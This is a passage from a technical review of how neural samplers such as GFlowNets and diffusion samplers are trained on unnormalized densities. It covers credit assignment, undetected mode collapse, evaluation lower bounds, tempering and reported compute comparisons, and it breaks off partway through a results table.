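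A different replacement keeps the regression and estimates the average direction with importance weights. For a given mixture X_t, the training code draws many endpoints from a simple distribution, weights each by R, and averages the directions to them. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Energy-based generator matching* and extend it to discrete objects. If one endpoint has a far higher R than the others, it determines nearly the whole average, so the estimate has high variance. To reduce the variance, the researchers sample points only a short time ahead instead of at the end, which makes the weights more even but requires a second network to estimate densities at intermediate times. They tested the method on discrete problems with up to 100 dimensions and on mixed discrete and continuous problems with up to 20.

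Flow Sampling, the 2026 method from Havens and colleagues, needs no importance weights and stays very close to the original regression:

| | Flow matching | Flow Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint X₁ | A sample from the dataset | An object that the current sampler generated |
| Input to the network | (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁ | (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁ |
| Value to predict | X₁ − X₀ | X₁ − X₀ + γ∇r(X₁) |
| Source of information about the target | Which endpoints appear | The gradient ∇r at each endpoint |
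| Cost of a new endpoint | Reading one item of data | Running the sampler and computing one gradient |

Here r is log R, and γ sets how much random noise the sampler adds at each step of generating an object. The noise spreads the objects out, and the gradient term pulls them back towards regions of higher density. Suppose the target is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that ∇r(x) = −x, while the sampler's current output has a standard deviation of 2. A pull of only x/4 would hold that wider spread steady against the noise. The gradient term gives a pull of x, so the next version of the sampler produces a narrower spread. The pull and the noise balance when the sampler's output matches the target.

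*Score-Calibrated Flow for Sampling from Unnormalized Densities* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved for a similar method that, under certain smoothness conditions, this kind of balance holds only at the target distribution. This doesn't guarantee that training reaches the target, because a sampler that never generates samples near a distant mode never computes a gradient there.

Flow Sampling alternates between two phases. In the first, the sampler generates a batch of objects, and the training code computes ∇r once for each object and stores the pair. In the second, the code trains the sampler for many steps on the stored pairs, combining each with new noise and new times. The number of gradient evaluations therefore equals the number of objects generated, however many training steps follow. The method needs a density with a gradient, such as one defined by a molecule's energy. Strings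 and graphs are discrete, so their densities have no such gradient.

### One score for a whole object

Pretraining provides a correct answer for almost every token. A sampler gets only one number, R(x), after it has written a whole passage. In trajectory balance, the same residual then multiplies the gradient for every token in the passage, whether or not that token affected the score. Working out which choices should change is the credit assignment problem.

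This happens even with two digits. The uniform sampler's residual on 00 is 1, so an update on that draw lowers the probability of both a first 0 and a second 0 after it. But the second choice needs no correction, because 00 and 01 should be equally likely. Draws of 01 cause the opposite error, and the two errors cancel over many draws. In a long passage, thousands of such errors have to cancel at once.

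A gradient of R, where one exists, gives more information per evaluation. A molecule of 50 atoms has 150 coordinates, and one gradient shows how the log-density changes along each of them. For discrete objects, researchers have instead tried to score unfinished ones. The detailed balance loss uses a second quantity F(s), the total of R over all the ways of completing a partial object s. For the four strings, F is 8 before any digit, 1 + 1 = 2 after a 0, and 2 + 4 = 6 after a 1. A perfect sampler chooses each next step in proportion to these totals, so a first 1 has probability 6/8. Each step then has its own residual, log F(before) + log q(step) − log F(after), and the residuals of the steps add up to the one for the whole string:

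| String | Residual of first digit | Residual of second digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 11 | −0.58 | −0.42 | −1 |

The separate residuals show that the whole error on 00 comes from its first digit. They also show that 10 has the right probability only because two errors cancel, which its total residual of 0 doesn't show.

F(s) is itself a sum over all completions of s, a smaller version of the normalizing constant. With 4,000 tokens still to come, this sum is too large to compute, so a network has to learn it. At the start of training, F is known only for finished objects, and the network's estimates for unfinished ones become accurate step by step, from the end backwards. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) warns that a wrong score at the end may take many updates to affect the earliest choices. Pretraining on text avoids this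 problem because each next token in the corpus is already a draw from the right conditional distribution, which accounts for every possible continuation.

Whitammer and colleagues designed trajectory balance to avoid this delay, since its residual covers all the steps at once. They compared it with flow matching for GFlowNets, an older step-by-step loss that shares only its name with the diffusion method. The task was to generate 120-bit strings, with 60 high-scoring strings hidden among them. The sampler wrote between 1 and 10 bits per step, so a string took between 120 and 12 steps. The step-by-step loss gave better results with fewer steps. Trajectory balance matched the scores best at every setting. The disadvantage of trajectory balance is noise, which can grow with the number of steps.

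Intermediate losses apply the same equation to partial paths of several steps. How much they help depends on the problem. For diffusion samplers, Sendera and colleagues found that these losses helped little and increased the compute needed for training.

Partial scores help more when R has a structure that the sampler can use. Each of the four weights is a product of two factors. The first is 2 if the first digit is 1, the second is 2 if both digits are 1, and each is otherwise 1. The training code can compute the first factor before the string is complete, so the network only has to learn a correction to it. This correction is 2 after a 0 and 3 after a 1, whereas the full totals are 2 and 6. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) uses a different kind of structure. When an object can be built in several orders, the paper's method assigns more of the credit to parts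 that high-scoring objects share.

*Delta-AI* (Falet, Lee and colleagues, 2023), also written Δ-AI, introduced the most local loss of this kind. It compares two objects that differ in a single variable. As in MCMC, Z cancels from the ratio of their densities, and so does every factor that doesn't involve the changed variable. For 10 and 11, the ratio R(11)/R(10) is 2, while the uniform sampler's ratio is 1. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of these two ratios. Training on this pair corrects the second digit after a 1 without changing anything else.

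In a chain of 1,000 variables where each interacts only with its neighbours, one update requires the values of about three variables and can leave the other 997 unspecified. On synthetic problems with similar structure, Falet and colleagues reported much faster training than with earlier GFlowNet losses, and convergence times comparable to or better than those of MCMC.

The saving depends on R being a product of factors that each involve only a few variables. Many scores don't factor this way. If x is a computer program and R(x) depends on how many tests it passes, changing one character can alter the result of every test, and an unfinished program may not run. The sampler then has to write the whole program before it gets any score.

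## Why a sampler can miss what it has never visited

Even with off-policy training, a sampler learns only from candidates that the training code tries. A small artificial target shows what happens when much of the probability lies on candidates it never tries, and why the failure is hard to notice.

### One string in a million

There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) strings of 20 binary digits. Suppose R gives every string a weight of 1, except one hidden string s, which has a weight of 2²⁰ − 1. The other strings also have a total weight of 2²⁰ − 1, so s has a probability of one half. The total weight Z is just under 2²¹.

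A learner with samples finds s almost immediately because half of all draws are s. The chance that ten draws all miss it is 1 in 1,024. A model fitted to enough draws gives s a probability of about one half, and its average loss can fall from 20 bits per string to 11, the entropy of the target.

A learner with only the density has to try strings until it finds one with a weight above 1. The weights it sees along the way don't guide the search, because a string that differs from s in one digit has the same weight as one that differs in all twenty. If the learner never repeats a string, it needs about 524,000 evaluations on average. Each extra digit doubles that number, but ten samples from the target are enough however long the strings are.

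A sampler in training does no better. Suppose it starts out uniform and has learned log₂ Z = 20, the value estimated from its own draws. The trajectory balance residual is then 20 − 20 − 0 = 0 for every string except s. Each draw has about a one-in-a-million chance of being s, and every other draw gives a gradient of zero, so the sampler stays uniform, with nearly half of the probability in the wrong place. If the sampler does draw s, the residual is −20, and the training code can store s in a replay buffer and train on it as often as necessary, so nearly all the compute goes into finding s.

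Mode collapse also happens with modes that are much easier to find, and a larger network does not necessarily prevent it. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) notes that even expressive networks that can represent several modes collapse. In its experiments on a simple target, two mechanisms cause the collapse. Parts of the model that could have covered different modes move to the same one, or the weight of one part shrinks towards zero.

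### Measurements that miss the problem

Researchers usually judge a sampler by the ratio R(x)/q(x), which they can compute for any candidate. Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, distinguish measures that average over the sampler's own draws from measures that average over samples from the target. The ELBO, which gave the learned value of log Z above, is of the former kind. Its counterpart is the evidence upper bound, or EUBO:

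ELBO = Σ q(x) log [R(x)/q(x)] = log Z − KL(q‖p)

EUBO = Σ p(x) log [R(x)/q(x)] = log Z + KL(p‖q)

The true log Z therefore always lies between the two bounds, and both equal it when the sampler is perfect.

For the uniform sampler, the base-2 logarithm of R(x)/q(x) is 20 for every ordinary string and 40 for s. The sampler almost never draws s, but half of the target's samples are s, so the two averages are very different:

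| Quantity | Averaged over | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | The sampler's draws | 20.00002 |
| log₂ Z | – | 21 |
| EUBO | The target's samples | 30 |

Reverse KL is therefore about 1 bit and forward KL about 9 bits. Reverse KL stays small even when a sampler misses much more of the target. If the sampler reproduces one part of the target exactly and never visits the rest, its reverse KL is log(1/ω), where ω is the target probability of the part it covers, so missing 90% of the target gives a reverse KL of only 3.3 bits.

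Someone who has only the sampler's draws can't detect even the 1-bit gap. They can measure the ELBO of 20, but they don't know that log Z is 21, and log Z would be 20 if every string had a weight of 1. The ELBO can also rank samplers in the wrong order. On one 64-dimensional target in *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025), the sampler with the highest ELBO had the worst EUBO.

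Another common measure is the effective sample size (ESS), which shows how evenly the importance weights w = R(x)/q(x) are spread over the sampler's draws:

ESS = (average of w)² / (average of w²)

The ESS lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, 1,000 weighted draws are worth roughly 500 independent samples from the target. If two modes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a sampler visits each half the time, the weights are in the ratio 9 to 1. The ESS is then 0.61, which is low enough to show that the sampler's proportions are wrong.

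For the hidden string, the true ESS of the uniform sampler is about 0.000004. But a batch of 1,000 draws misses s 99.9% of the time, and then all the weights are equal and the measured ESS is 1, the highest possible value. If a sampler can never produce the missing part of the target, the omission can't be detected from the measured ESS, even with unlimited draws. Xu (2026) proved in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* that the ESS is exactly 1 for a sampler that reproduces one part of the target perfectly and leaves out the rest, however large the omission. In Xu's example, the target has eight bell-shaped modes in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduces only one of them has an ESS of about 0.99 but misses 87% of the probability.

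### What reveals a missing mode

Ten samples from the target are enough to estimate the EUBO and reveal the problem, because about five of them will be a string to which the sampler gives a probability of one in a million. But a researcher who had such samples could have trained on them. Blessing and colleagues had samples for only five of the twelve targets in their benchmark.

Knowing Z from another source also helps, though for most hard targets nobody knows it. The average of R(x)/q(x) over the sampler's draws estimates Z, but Xu proved that if the sampler never visits some modes, the average converges to Z × (1 − M), where M is the probability of those modes. In the 20-bit example, a typical batch gives 2²⁰, half of the true value, so someone who knew Z could tell that half of the probability was missing, but not where it was.

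When the target is a posterior, the prior can also help reveal missed modes. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), a paper on checking approximate posteriors, explains that any divergence estimated from the approximation's own draws can't detect modes that those draws miss. One of its tests avoids this by drawing a true hypothesis from the prior, simulating data from it, and checking whether the approximate posterior covers it. If a sampler regularly misses modes, its approximate posterior will regularly fail to cover the true hypothesis. Because the test uses simulated data, however, it may not reveal a missed mode that appears only with the real data.

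Density evaluations alone can't show that a sampler has found every mode, though a search may happen to find one it missed. After 500,000 scores of 1, the hidden string may be among the remaining 548,576 strings, or there may be no hidden string. Xu proved a similar result for continuous targets evaluated to finite precision. For any finite set of evaluations, there are two targets that give matching values, but a sampler that covers nearly all of one can miss nearly all of the other.

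### Lower bounds on the number of evaluations

No other search method could find the hidden string much faster. Suppose someone picks s at random from the 2ⁿ strings of n digits and an algorithm makes K evaluations. As long as every score is 1, the algorithm behaves as it would if there were no hidden string. Its K evaluations and one final output give it K + 1 chances to hit s, so it outputs s with a probability of at most (K + 1)/2ⁿ. The correct probability is one half, but with 20 digits, reaching even one quarter takes about 262,000 evaluations. This limit applies to every algorithm that learns about R only by evaluating it, including any neural network.

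One might hope that the problem disappears when R is smooth, since a smooth function can't have an isolated spike. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, proved that it doesn't. They consider targets in d dimensions with density proportional to exp(−f(x)), and make two assumptions about them:

- The average squared distance of a sample from the origin is at most M.
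- The gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance.

The algorithm can compute f and its gradient at any point it chooses. Its output must be within a total variation distance ε of the target, meaning that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by at most ε. For ε below 1/32 and d of at least 5, an algorithm that succeeds on every such target needs at least (LM/(dε))^(cd) evaluations, where c is a positive constant. When LM/(dε) is large, c is about one half. If LM = d, as for a standard bell curve, and ε = 0.01, the bound is roughly 10^d, ignoring constant factors, or 10²⁰ evaluations in 20 dimensions.

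The proof by He and Zhang starts with a smooth base target and fits many separate balls inside it. Each ball defines a new target, in which the density is raised smoothly inside that ball until the ball holds about ε more probability. Evaluations outside the ball give the same answers as for the base target, so an algorithm has to check almost every ball. The number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension. Shrinking a ball's radius to a tenth leaves a thousandth of its volume in three dimensions, but only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of it in 100 dimensions. The raised region can therefore be wide enough for the density to stay smooth and still occupy almost none of the space.

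He and Zhang also give an algorithm whose number of evaluations has the same form as the lower bound, so exponential growth with the dimension is the true worst case. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) gives an algorithm whose number of evaluations grows only polynomially in every parameter except the dimension, which makes targets with many separate modes manageable when there are few dimensions.

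A target can be hard to sample without having many modes. In *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II* (2018), Ge, Lee and Risteski construct such a target from two bell curves, one with twice the variance of the other, and change the combined density by at most a factor of two. After the change, the narrow curve affects the density only in a region that covers an exponentially small fraction of directions. Even with gradients, any algorithm needs a number of density evaluations that grows exponentially with the dimension to get within 0.3 of this target in total variation.

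The same target is easy to sample from when some samples are already available. Koehler, Lee and Vuong (2024), in *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization*, start MCMC walks from samples of the target. Each walk only has to explore the mode where it begins, because the samples place the walks in the modes in roughly the right proportions. For k modes and an error of ε, the number of samples required is about k/ε², up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Ignoring those factors, two modes and an error of 5% require about 800 samples in any dimension.

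The lower bounds apply to an algorithm that gets no samples, can only evaluate R and perhaps its gradient, and must succeed on every target in a broad class. They imply that some targets in the class are hard, but not that any particular posterior is. They also don't cover an algorithm that uses further knowledge about its target.

### Hard targets with nothing hidden

The formula for R is one kind of further knowledge. In the 20-bit example, someone who read the program that computes R might find s written in it. For other targets, reading the program probably doesn't help.

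A logical formula with n yes/no variables might look like "(A or not B) and (B or C)", but with many more clauses. An assignment of yes or no to every variable satisfies the formula if it makes all the clauses true. Suppose each satisfying assignment has weight 1 and every other assignment has weight 4⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the total weight of those that fail is at most 2⁻ⁿ. If the formula has any satisfying assignment, nearly all the probability is on satisfying ones.

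If a formula has a satisfying assignment, an accurate sampler for this target would therefore output one almost every time, so checking a single sample would again almost always reveal whether one exists. Deciding this is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for such problems. If they are right, no efficient sampler is accurate for every formula, even though R is short, public and quick to compute.

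This target is also a posterior. The prior gives every assignment the same probability, and the data are the observation that the formula is true. Posteriors in ordinary statistics can be just as hard. *Beyond Log-concavity* (Ge, Lee and Risteski, 2017) points out that even approximating the normalizing constant can be NP-hard for topic models, which are simple models of the subjects that documents discuss.

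Unlike the lower bounds on evaluations, this result depends on an unproved belief about computation. It is also a worst-case result, and the worst case may be rare in practice. Engineers routinely satisfy formulas with many thousands of variables using programs called SAT solvers, which can exploit the regularities that formulas from real problems usually have.

### The argument from structure

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument for trained samplers, starting from the difficulty MCMC walks have in crossing between modes. In *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Bengio notes that a GFlowNet doesn't have this problem because it builds every object from scratch, so consecutive draws can come from different modes, however far apart they are. The sampler still has to discover the modes during training, which Bengio says requires exploration.

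The second part of the argument concerns discovering new modes. An MCMC walk keeps only its current position and makes no further use of the candidates it has already scored. These candidates are data about R, and a neural network can learn patterns from them. If the known modes follow a pattern, the network can predict where others should be. Off-policy training makes it possible to test those predictions, and a wrong guess uses only one evaluation. Machine learning succeeds on images and text because networks generalize from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and Bengio and colleagues expect networks to generalize from scored candidates too.

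A variant of the 20-bit example shows how much this could save. Let a be the first ten digits of a string and b the last ten, and let R = f(a) × g(b). f is 10,000 for two special values of a and 1 for the other 1,022, and g does the same for b. In four strings, both halves are special. Each of these strings has weight 100 million, and together they hold about 90% of the probability. On a grid with a along one side and b along the other, these four modes are the corners of a rectangle, much like the square of modes that Jain and colleagues describe.

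After finding three corners, a learner can predict the fourth and confirm it with one evaluation. The structure also helps the learner find the first corner, because a string with one special half scores at least 10,000 even if the other half is wrong. A learner who knows that R is a product can hold b fixed and try every value of a, then hold a fixed and try every value of b. These 2,047 evaluations determine all 1,048,576 weights.

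The saving depends entirely on R having this form. Suppose someone changes the weight of one ordinary string to 442 million, as much as all the others combined. The chance that this string is among the 2,047 the learner tries is only 0.2%. Otherwise, the learner gets the same scores as before and misses half of the probability, because the known modes contain no information about a mode that doesn't follow their pattern.

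The argument works when the missing modes resemble the known ones in a way the network can learn, the search has already found enough modes to show the pattern, and the network picks the right pattern. Modes at three corners of a rectangle are equally consistent with a target that has a fourth mode at the remaining corner and one that has only three. Evaluating the density at that corner settles the question, but only if the sampler proposes that point.

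### Evidence that networks find the structure

*On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (Krichel, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) calls generalization to unseen parts of R the "aspirational strength" of GFlowNets. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and E. Bengio, 2024) tests this directly. Its main tests use all 72,296 graphs of up to seven nodes in two colours, which are few enough to compute the exact probabilities for comparison.

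In one test, researchers computed the choices that a perfect GFlowNet would make and trained networks to reproduce them for 90% of the graphs. The other 10% were whole families of related graphs, which makes the test harder than holding out graphs at random. The networks still predicted the choices for the held-out graphs well. On some measures, these networks came closer to the target than a GFlowNet trained in the usual way, which could visit every graph.

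In another test, Atanackovic and Bengio shuffled the scores among the graphs, so that the scores were unrelated to the graphs' features. Networks trained to predict the shuffled scores made almost no progress at first and then had to memorize them. With the original scores, the networks learned steadily from the start. This supports the claim that networks exploit structure in R, and confirms that the benefit disappears without it.

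These tests don't show that a sampler can discover unknown modes. The researchers computed the perfect choices from the scores of all the graphs, including the held-out ones, and they acknowledge that this leaks information about the test set. A sampler in real use doesn't have these perfect choices to learn from.

They also found that off-policy training, which the argument relies on to check predicted modes, can fail. On the harder graph tasks, GFlowNets trained on candidates from other sources sometimes reproduced the target distribution very poorly. These networks still implied reasonable scores for unseen graphs, so they had learned something about R without learning to sample from it. Off-policy training worked adequately on simpler grid and sequence tasks.

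### Exploration, tempering and gradients

Researchers can also improve the search itself, for example by rewarding novelty. Kim and colleagues run MCMC walks alongside the sampler and add a bonus to R in unfamiliar regions. They measure familiarity by training one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random parameters. The prediction error is small for objects like those seen before and large for new kinds of object. The bonus affects only where the walks go. The sampler still trains on the original R with trajectory balance, so its target stays the same.

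Kim and colleagues also found that samplers tend to concentrate on the modes they find early, so the training code periodically resets the sampler's network. The code keeps the stored candidates and the estimate of log Z, which lets the new network learn from everything found so far without the old network's bias toward those early modes.

Exploration helps little in finding the hidden string. A search that picks strings at random, with repeats, needs about 1,049,000 evaluations on average, and one that never repeats a string needs about 524,000, so avoiding repeats only halves the number of evaluations. Exploration helps more when unfamiliar regions contain partial clues, such as the strings with one special half.

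Tempering makes the modes easier to reach by flattening the target. It replaces R with R^β, where β is between 0 and 1 and a smaller β means a higher temperature. Suppose two bell-shaped modes of equal width are 20 standard deviations apart. The density midway between them is about 10⁻²² of its value at the peaks, so an MCMC walk practically never crosses. With β = 0.04, the density at the midpoint rises to about 14% of the peak value, and the walk crosses easily.

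A walk at a high temperature samples from the wrong distribution, so *simulated tempering* moves the walk among several temperatures and keeps only the positions at β = 1. It accepts or rejects each change of temperature by a rule like the Metropolis algorithm's, and this rule preserves the correct distribution at every temperature. Ge and colleagues proved that simulated tempering can sample from mixtures of bell curves with equal widths in time that grows only polynomially with the dimension and the distance between the modes. The running time also grows as the smallest mode's probability shrinks.

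Tempering can fail when the modes differ in width, because flattening the density favours wide modes. Suppose two well-separated bell curves in 100 dimensions have equal probability, but one has twice the variance of the other. At β = 0.5, the wider one has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times the probability of the narrower one. A walk at that temperature almost never enters the narrow mode, so it can't bring samples from that mode back to the lower temperatures. Gabrié describes a physical version of the problem, in which heating a simulated protein unfolds it completely, and the resulting shapes contain little information about the folded shape.

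Tempering can also be part of a sampler's training. *FUND* (Kanaujia and Arora, 2026) first trains a sampler on a nearly flat version of the target, then raises β in small steps, each time reweighting the sampler's draws towards the next, sharper version. The modes separate gradually, so a sampler that covers the early version can follow each of them, provided that each mode grows out of a region the sampler already visits. But at β = 0.5, the hidden string s has a weight of 1,024 among more than a million strings of weight 1, so its probability is only 0.1%. Flattening makes s rarer and gives its neighbours no more weight than other strings.

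For continuous targets, a search can start from many random points and climb from each along the gradient of log R to a nearby peak. Xu uses this to check trained samplers, since a single point in a missed mode proves that the mode exists. The check estimates each mode's probability from the height and curvature of its peak, then compares it with the share of the sampler's draws near that peak. On a 16-dimensional target with 32 modes, it measured the missing probability to within about 0.2 percentage points, using 2.7% of the compute needed to train the sampler.

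The climb finds a mode only if one of the starting points leads to it. If one start in a thousand leads to a particular mode, 1,024 starts miss it 36% of the time. There can also be too many modes to find. Xu tried the search on a cluster of 13 atoms that has about 1,500 stable arrangements, and 6,000 starts found fewer than 450 of them. This was enough at low temperatures, because one easily found arrangement held nearly all the probability. At higher temperatures, the probability shifted to arrangements with broad, gently curved peaks, which the climbs seldom reached. A search with 500 starts then captured only 3–4% of the weight that the longer search had found.

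In He and Zhang's construction, gradients don't help, because the gradient outside the raised ball is the same with or without the ball.

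## What experiments show about the cost

Lower bounds describe the hardest targets in a broad class. To learn how much compute a sampler needs on a more ordinary target, researchers train one and usually count density evaluations, because evaluating R is often the slow part of the computation in physics and chemistry. Some also report training steps or GPU hours.

### Samplers with the gradient built in

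In *No Trick, No Treat*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the compute needed to train diffusion samplers. They used an invertible network called a normalizing flow to build a sampler that can be trained without generating complete paths, and tested it on a two-dimensional target with three modes. Its samples covered all three modes before training but not afterward. An existing method, the denoising diffusion sampler (DDS), succeeds with the same objective, so the researchers looked for the cause of the failure in the network.

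At each step of a path, the DDS network moves the current point x in this direction:

A(x, t) + B(t) × ∇log R(x)

A and B are learned, and training starts with A close to 0 and B equal to 1. The untrained sampler therefore already moves towards higher density with added noise, roughly as in Langevin dynamics, a gradient-based form of MCMC. He, Du and colleagues call the gradient term Langevin preconditioning, and they found it in some form in nearly every successful sampler they reviewed. It requires a gradient at every step, so a path of 100 steps takes 100 gradient evaluations. The trained sampler still needs these evaluations for each object it draws, and Kim and colleagues point out that this reduces the main benefit of amortization.

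He, Du and colleagues removed the term to see how much it matters. They tested DDS and controlled Monte Carlo diffusion (CMCD), which guides samples through a fixed series of intermediate distributions, on a mixture of 40 bell curves in two dimensions. They trained each method with reverse KL, trajectory balance, and the log-variance loss, which resembles trajectory balance with log Z estimated from each batch. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the sampler's output and true samples (lower is better).

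| Method and loss | With gradient | Without gradient | Without gradient, from a good start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, reverse KL | 0.074 | 1.497 | 0.333 |
| DDS, log-variance | 0.064 | 1.938 | 0.014 |
| DDS, trajectory balance | 0.054 | 4.413 | 0.015 |
| CMCD, reverse KL | 0.075 | 4.011 | 1.827 |
| CMCD, log-variance | 0.017 | Unstable | 0.036 |
| CMCD, trajectory balance | 0.035 | Unstable | 0.130 |

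Without the gradient, every combination collapsed or became unstable. Poor exploration doesn't explain this, because the samplers' initial output already covered all 40 modes. Network size doesn't explain it either, because the researchers gave the versions without the gradient larger networks. Replacing the gradient with log R(x) itself as an extra input to DDS didn't help, with discrepancies between 2.0 and 4.6.

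For the last column, the researchers first trained a network that lacked the gradient to imitate a finished sampler that had it. The imitations scored 0.121 for DDS and 0.079 for CMCD, so a network can represent this target without the gradient. Further training improved both imitations when it used the log-variance loss but made both worse when it used reverse KL. The gradient therefore seems to matter most for initially getting a sampler near the target.

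The exception was the physics-informed loss, or PINN loss, which checks at many points whether the network moves probability as the intermediate distributions require. Its discrepancy was 0.0034 with the gradient and 0.0040 without. But these runs used intermediate distributions that slide the 40 peaks outwards from the centre. Constructing these requires knowing where the peaks are, so much of the search was already done before the runs began. With a more general interpolation, the discrepancy was 0.17 at best, and about 7 when the starting distribution was too narrow.

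Kim and colleagues got a similar result on the 40-mode mixture with their own code. They measured the gap between the EUBO and the ELBO, which is zero for a perfect sampler. Plain trajectory balance left a gap of 100 after 100 million evaluations. With the gradient added, the gap was 0.87 after 160 million. But the gradient-based versions converged poorly on clusters of particles, so they were left out of that comparison.

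### Finding the samples first

A sampler with the gradient built in spends much of its training running something close to MCMC, so He, Du and colleagues asked whether it would take less compute to run MCMC itself and then train on the output. They used parallel tempering, a relative of simulated tempering. It runs walks at several temperatures at once and sometimes swaps the positions of two walks at neighbouring temperatures, so the walk at the target's own temperature can reach regions that the hotter walks found. The researchers then fitted an ordinary diffusion model to the resulting samples.

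The paper plots sample quality against the number of density evaluations on the 40-mode mixture, both for several samplers and for the two-stage method of running MCMC first and fitting a model afterwards. Almost all the samplers needed several orders of magnitude more evaluations than parallel tempering. The paper concludes that the two-stage method is still the most efficient practical approach.

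This experiment comes closest to separating the compute used to find samples from the compute used to fit them. All the density evaluations occur in the first stage, and the second stage, like pretraining, reads samples and never computes R. In a sampler's usual training loop, the same evaluation helps both to locate a mode and to adjust the network, so the total can't be divided between the two tasks. Fitting needed no evaluations here, which suggests that the samplers used their enormous numbers of evaluations to find the modes and avoid losing them.

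The size of the difference may not carry over to other targets. This target has only two dimensions and is a mixture of equally wide bell curves, the case in which Ge and colleagues proved that simulated tempering works efficiently. The plot also shows only the number of evaluations, not the compute each network used.

### Splitting the budget between search and learning

Because of this finding, Kim and colleagues put MCMC inside the training of a sampler. Their search-guided diffusion sampler, described earlier, rewards MCMC walks for novelty and trains on the resulting samples. They counted evaluations separately for the search and the learning.

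The main test target, Manywell, consists of independent pairs of coordinates. Each pair has two wells, one slightly deeper than the other, so a 128-dimensional target has 64 pairs and 2⁶⁴ modes, or about 18 billion billion. The search used 12 million evaluations and the learning used 8 million.

| Method | Evaluations, 64 dimensions | Gap | Evaluations, 128 dimensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
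| Trajectory balance | 100 million | 544 | 100 million | 786 |
| Trajectory balance with gradient | 180 million | 45.5 | 300 million | 94.3 |
| Best competing variant | 320 million | 26.7 | 240 million | 93.4 |
| Search-guided sampler | 20 million | 16.3 | 20 million | 70.4 |

The search-guided sampler had the smallest gap while using a twelfth to a sixteenth as many evaluations as its best competitor. In 32 dimensions, however, its gap was 3.9 after 20 million evaluations, while trajectory balance with local search reached 2.9 after 290 million. With the same 20 million evaluations, the search-guided sampler's gap roughly quadrupled each time the number of dimensions doubled, rising to 16.3 in 64 dimensions and 70.4 in 128. Gaps are in units of natural logarithms, so a sampler with a gap of 70 is far from accurate.

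The 8 million evaluations for learning helped both to fit the sampler and to correct the relative probabilities of the wells. Only the half of the training updates that used the sampler's own new draws needed evaluations, since the other half replayed stored candidates. Short MCMC runs had found the wells but got their relative probabilities wrong, and training on the density brought the proportions closer to the true ones.

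Kim and colleagues also tried using all 20 million evaluations for MCMC, then fitting a model by maximum likelihood. They used annealed importance sampling, which moves samples through a series of distributions that gradually turn into the target. The fitted model failed on the 128-dimensional target.

This result seems to contradict the one from parallel tempering, but the test conditions were unfavorable. Each MCMC trajectory had 10,000 steps, so 20 million evaluations were enough for only about 2,000 trajectories. The search-guided method's own searches used 100-step trajectories and produced 120,000 of them. A shortage of samples could account for much of the failure, and parallel tempering might have done better with the same budget.

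The same comparison on a real molecule, the 22-atom alanine dipeptide, gave nearly equal results when each method had about a million evaluations. The fitted model reached an ELBO of 520,618 and an EUBO of 538,032, against 520,916 and 538,025 for the search-guided sampler. The gap between ELBO and EUBO is about 17,000 for both models, so neither is accurate by this measure, even though both produced physically plausible shapes. Samplers that searched without independent MCMC runs did not produce plausible shapes.

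MCMC search doesn't always help much. On a cluster of 13 particles (39 coordinates), the path integral sampler, an older method trained with reverse KL, had a gap of 2.0 after 370,000 evaluations, and the search-guided sampler had a gap of 1.5 after the same number. On a cluster of 55 particles (165 coordinates), the reported gaps after 45,000 evaluations each were 45.5 for the path integral sampler and 33.0 for the search-guided sampler.

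### Getting more from each evaluation

Flow Sampling, a 2026 method from Havens and colleagues, is the strongest case that samplers can come to need much less compute. It computes one gradient for each generated object and reuses that gradient over many training steps. The older samplers in Kim and colleagues' tests mostly used paths of 100 steps. With a gradient at every step, 10 million gradient evaluations would produce 100,000 objects, while Flow Sampling would produce 10 million. But finding a distant mode may still take a great many objects.

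He, Blessing and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Neural Samplers on Discrete Spaces*, say that Flow Sampling and similar methods have made realistic materials feasible for samplers. They cite *Atlas*, a 2026 sampler for amorphous materials, as substantially more efficient than classical Monte Carlo. This finding is the most direct response so far to the 2025 comparison, though it concerns a different kind of target. *Atlas* is also meant to serve many materials, and the value of such a sampler depends on how many of them its training compute is spread over.

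Their own method, DIG-IN, extends the approach to discrete objects, for which R has no gradient. It takes an object that the current sampler generated, changes one position at a time to each possible value, and computes R for every change. Comparing the scores for a position gives the exact probability of each value there, given the values at all the other positions. In the example with four strings, if the sampler draws 10, the method compares R(10) = 2 with R(11) = 4. When the first digit is 1, the second should therefore be 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The researchers call these probabilities Gibbs labels.

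The network then learns to fill in hidden positions, as some language models do, with the Gibbs label as the correct answer. A Gibbs label covers every possible value at a position, whereas a text supplies a single token. He, Blessing and colleagues proved that, on samples from the target, Gibbs labels give a loss with the same optimum as single-value labels and no more variance at each position. Because the objects actually come from the current sampler rather than the target, the method also needs importance weights, which it weakens whenever a few objects would dominate an update.

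The main tests used the Ising and Potts models, standard models of magnetism in which each site on a grid tends to have the same value as its neighbours. The Ising grid had 625 sites with two possible values each, and the Potts grid had 256 sites with three. At low temperatures nearly all the sites have the same value, which gives the Ising model two equally probable modes and the Potts model three. Every method trained for 150,000 steps, with one H100 GPU per run.

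| Method, low-temperature Ising model | Effective sample size | Error in log Z | Error in mode probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDNS | 0.983 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| PDNS | 0.988 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
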